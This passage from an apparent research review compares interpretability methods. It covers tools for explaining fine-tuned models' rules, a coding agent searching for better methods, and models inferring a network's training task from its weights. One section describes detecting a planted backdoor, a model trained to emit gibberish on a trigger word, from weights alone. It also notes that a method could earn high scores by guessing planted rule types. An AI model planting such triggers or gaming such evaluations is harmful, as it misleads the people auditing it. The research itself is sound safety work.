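| Autoencoder features, unfiltered | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly scored the same fields higher regardless of the rule. Scores from gradients and relevance patching depended on whether the rule used the field. This dependence was strongest for relevance patching, which also raised accuracy most. Changing an unused field doesn't change the decision, so these two tools seem to help by showing which inputs causally matter.

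This comparison covers only a handful of tools and 80 models from one scenario. A check on all ten fields gave a similar result. Scores from gradients or relevance patching ranked a field from the rule above one outside it at least 79% of the time, while autoencoder scores did no better than chance. A stricter test would give GPT-5.1 the true list of fields instead of a tool's output. If accuracy rose about as much as it did with relevance patching, causal relevance would be enough to explain the gain.

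However, Pando's planted answer concerns input fields, not the components that process them, so a system could score perfectly without locating any step of the computation. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the fine-tuned models contain explicit decision trees.

### An agent that improves the method

In Pando, Zhong and colleagues also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to improve the explanation system by running experiments in a loop. It tried 78 variants in about 25.5 hours, for roughly $600. It could test them only on car models without explanations, and the team then checked the improvements on the other models.

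| Models | Relevance patching | Claude Code's final system |
|---|---|---|
| Car purchases, used for development | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Other scenarios | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Misleading explanations | 78.7% | 79.5% |

Most of these gains are within the margin of error. The final system uses relevance patching, candidate rules generated by a program, prompts for checking each rule, and more compact formatting. Claude Code discarded more than 45 other attempts, including several that used autoencoder features and attention weights, and found no new source of information about the models. On the other scenarios, a gain of 1.4 points cost $600, or about $430 per point. This is a development cost, so it would matter less if many people used the resulting system.

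Because a program can mark the answers, it could also reward a method for both the accuracy it adds and the computation it saves. One possible reward is

R = (a₁ − a₀) + λ(c₀ − c₁) / c₀,

where a is accuracy, c is computation, and 0 and 1 stand for working without and with the method. Someone has to choose λ, which sets how much accuracy is worth giving up to save computation. They also have to decide whether c₁ includes preparation, such as training an autoencoder or Claude Code's $600 search. Leaving preparation out favours methods that need a lot of it.

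The reward should come from tasks that the method's developer has never seen, or the method may learn shortcuts. Even then, a method could get a high reward by guessing the kind of rule that experimenters tend to plant, without examining the network.

### Reading weights without running the network

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could often tell what a small network had been trained to do from its weights, printed as text. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, summarises their eight experiments. Four involved repairing or writing networks, which the researchers scored by performance. The other four had answers that could be marked right or wrong:

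| Task | Source of the known answer | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | Training task | 4 of 4 games |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | Training images | 3 of 3 shapes |
| Name the language a small text model learned | Training text | 6 of 6 attempts |
| List that model's copying heads | Separate measurements | Exact for all 3 models |
| Say which of two models flatters the user | Fine-tuning | 0 of 4 from weights alone, 3 of 3 pairs with attention patterns |

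The third and fourth tasks belong to one experiment. The copying heads are the only known answer about the mechanism, and the researchers measured them instead of planting them. For the other tasks, the known answer is what the network was trained on.

An agent can name a network's training data correctly by giving a likely answer, without understanding the weights. Kundu repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks and found both successes and guesses. Claude named three of four Atari games, in 14 of 20 attempts, and recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. But when asked which language three small text models had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although one model had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. It did find a familiar mechanism in the weights in those runs, as its list of copying heads always included the one Kundu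 had measured.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave the game test to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both named the right game in all 12 attempts but did no better than chance when the weights were shuffled, so they weren't just guessing. However, the task is easy to solve by plotting the first-layer weights. The networks receive a 10 × 10 grid for each type of object, such as the player or obstacles, so each of these weights belongs to a known square and object type. A simple plot shows Breakout's paddle as a row and Pac-Man's maze as corridors.

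Goworek and colleagues therefore trained networks on three other games. Astra reconstructed the layout in every run but mostly missed the rules. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. Astra found the nine holes and identified the game, but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, an asteroid dodges bullets while falling towards the spaceship that fires them. Astra called it Frogger three times and never identified where the bullets came from.

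Astra did better in one of three runs on a shooting game. The player never leaves the middle row, yet the weights for "up" and "down" were strong, so Astra inferred that these actions must do something else and correctly suggested that they fire shots. In the other two runs, it mistook the targets for things to catch.

Reading a network's weights also seems to get harder as the network grows. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) reports a study by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse on networks of 3,457. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes the model it tested as reading weights by "local arithmetic plus priors" rather than by tracing the computation through the network.

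Cost is another obstacle. Kundu's 193 runs cost $83.38 in total, or about 43 cents each, but the networks were mostly tiny. The more compact of his two three-decimal formats took 2.6 tokens per weight. At that rate, GPT-2 Small's 124 million weights would take more than 300 million tokens.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

Goworek and colleagues also planted a fault in small language models. They trained a model with 190 million parameters to write gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared, and gave Astra the weights of both this model and a clean one. Astra could read files but not run code.

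Astra picked the right model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples were mixed in throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. In a third test, Astra correctly picked the malicious one of two adapters in 23 of 32 cases. It did no better than chance when the malicious behaviour depended on a trigger.

Astra never identified the trigger or described what the poisoned model did. In the ten runs where it picked the correct model, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained input weights in only one of the models, and concluded that those tokens were the trigger. The weights were more likely trained as a by-product of the gibberish, which was drawn from the whole vocabulary. Scoring only the choice of model would have counted these runs as fully correct. Goworek and colleagues could see that Astra's explanation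 was wrong because the planted answer also included the trigger and the behaviour.

### A network with a known mechanism

The same replication includes a network for which both the algorithm and its location were known from the start. Goworek and colleagues had Astra write the weights of a Breakout network directly, without training, and describe its design. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there.

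They then gave the weights and the rules of the game to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra, and asked each to translate the network into a Python program. Both could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both accounts of the units matched the original design. Claude used about 37,000 output tokens and Astra about 9,000.

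This is the clearest success for AI-written explanations in any of these trials, but the network was unusually easy to read. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero, and its main units act as on-off switches. A network trained on the same game uses nearly all its weights, most of them small. Goworek and colleagues accept that no one has yet shown how relevant such test cases are to normally trained networks. They did the work in three days and ran each test only a few times.

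### Changing only the restriction

The most direct way to measure how much abstract criteria help an agent would be to give one agent a fixed budget and vary only how tightly its hypotheses are restricted. None of these trials does that, but three comparisons come fairly close.

In the first, Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout translation without telling the models anything about the game. Both models still reproduced the network's outputs exactly, but they used more output tokens. Claude's count rose from about 37,000 to 46,000, and Astra's from about 9,000 to 21,000. With so few runs, some of the increase may be due to chance.

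The second comes from Pando, which includes a simple program limited to decision trees. The program samples trees that agree with the ten examples and takes a vote among them on each new input, without using the model's internals.

| System | No explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, examples only | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Voting among decision trees | 77.1% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 with relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.7% |

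When the explanations were misleading, knowing the right family of rules helped about as much as the best internal tool. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the hypotheses, because it also replaces the language model with a program. The program also relied on the experimenters' knowledge that the rule was a decision tree, and nobody has that kind of knowledge about an ordinary model.

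In FIND, the third comparison, relevant starting inputs made the agents more accurate, perhaps because they pointed the search towards better hypotheses. The inputs may also have been more informative experiments.

A cleaner trial could use a network with a planted circuit and allow the same agent 100 experiments in each condition. In one condition the agent would consider every component, and in another only those that had passed a test of causal relevance, with the experiments used for that test counted toward the 100. A third condition should use a restriction that wrongly excludes the true mechanism, to measure the harm from a bad assumption. The trial would need to enforce the limit strictly. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark of reading, repairing and writing weights, already audits computation and limits edits so that agents can't succeed by brute-force trial and error.

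### Simulated systems that are not networks

Agents have also searched for planted mechanisms in simulated systems other than neural networks. These trials test how agents search, but they involve no network components or alignment map.

*Searching for What Matters* (2026) planted 351 causal relationships in 15 artificial data tables. After accepting a hypothesis, its agent removes the variation that the hypothesis explains and searches the rest. The agent had an F1 score of 0.49, against 0.35 for the best alternative, and it still recovered more relationships when all systems could propose the same number of hypotheses. In most failures, the agent found a relevant variable but got the form or conditions of the relationship wrong. This resembles the gap in Pando between finding the fields and finding the rule.

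In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) studied simulated chemical reactions, blood glucose and a biological neuron. A language model proposes equations, and the system chooses the experiment for which the remaining candidates' predictions differ most. It was allowed a total of 25 experiments for the chemical reactions, 6 for blood glucose and 10 for the neuron. Murphy reports that it made better use of its data than several alternatives. The system was scored on predictions for new experiments, not on recovering the true equations, because different mechanisms can give similar predictions.
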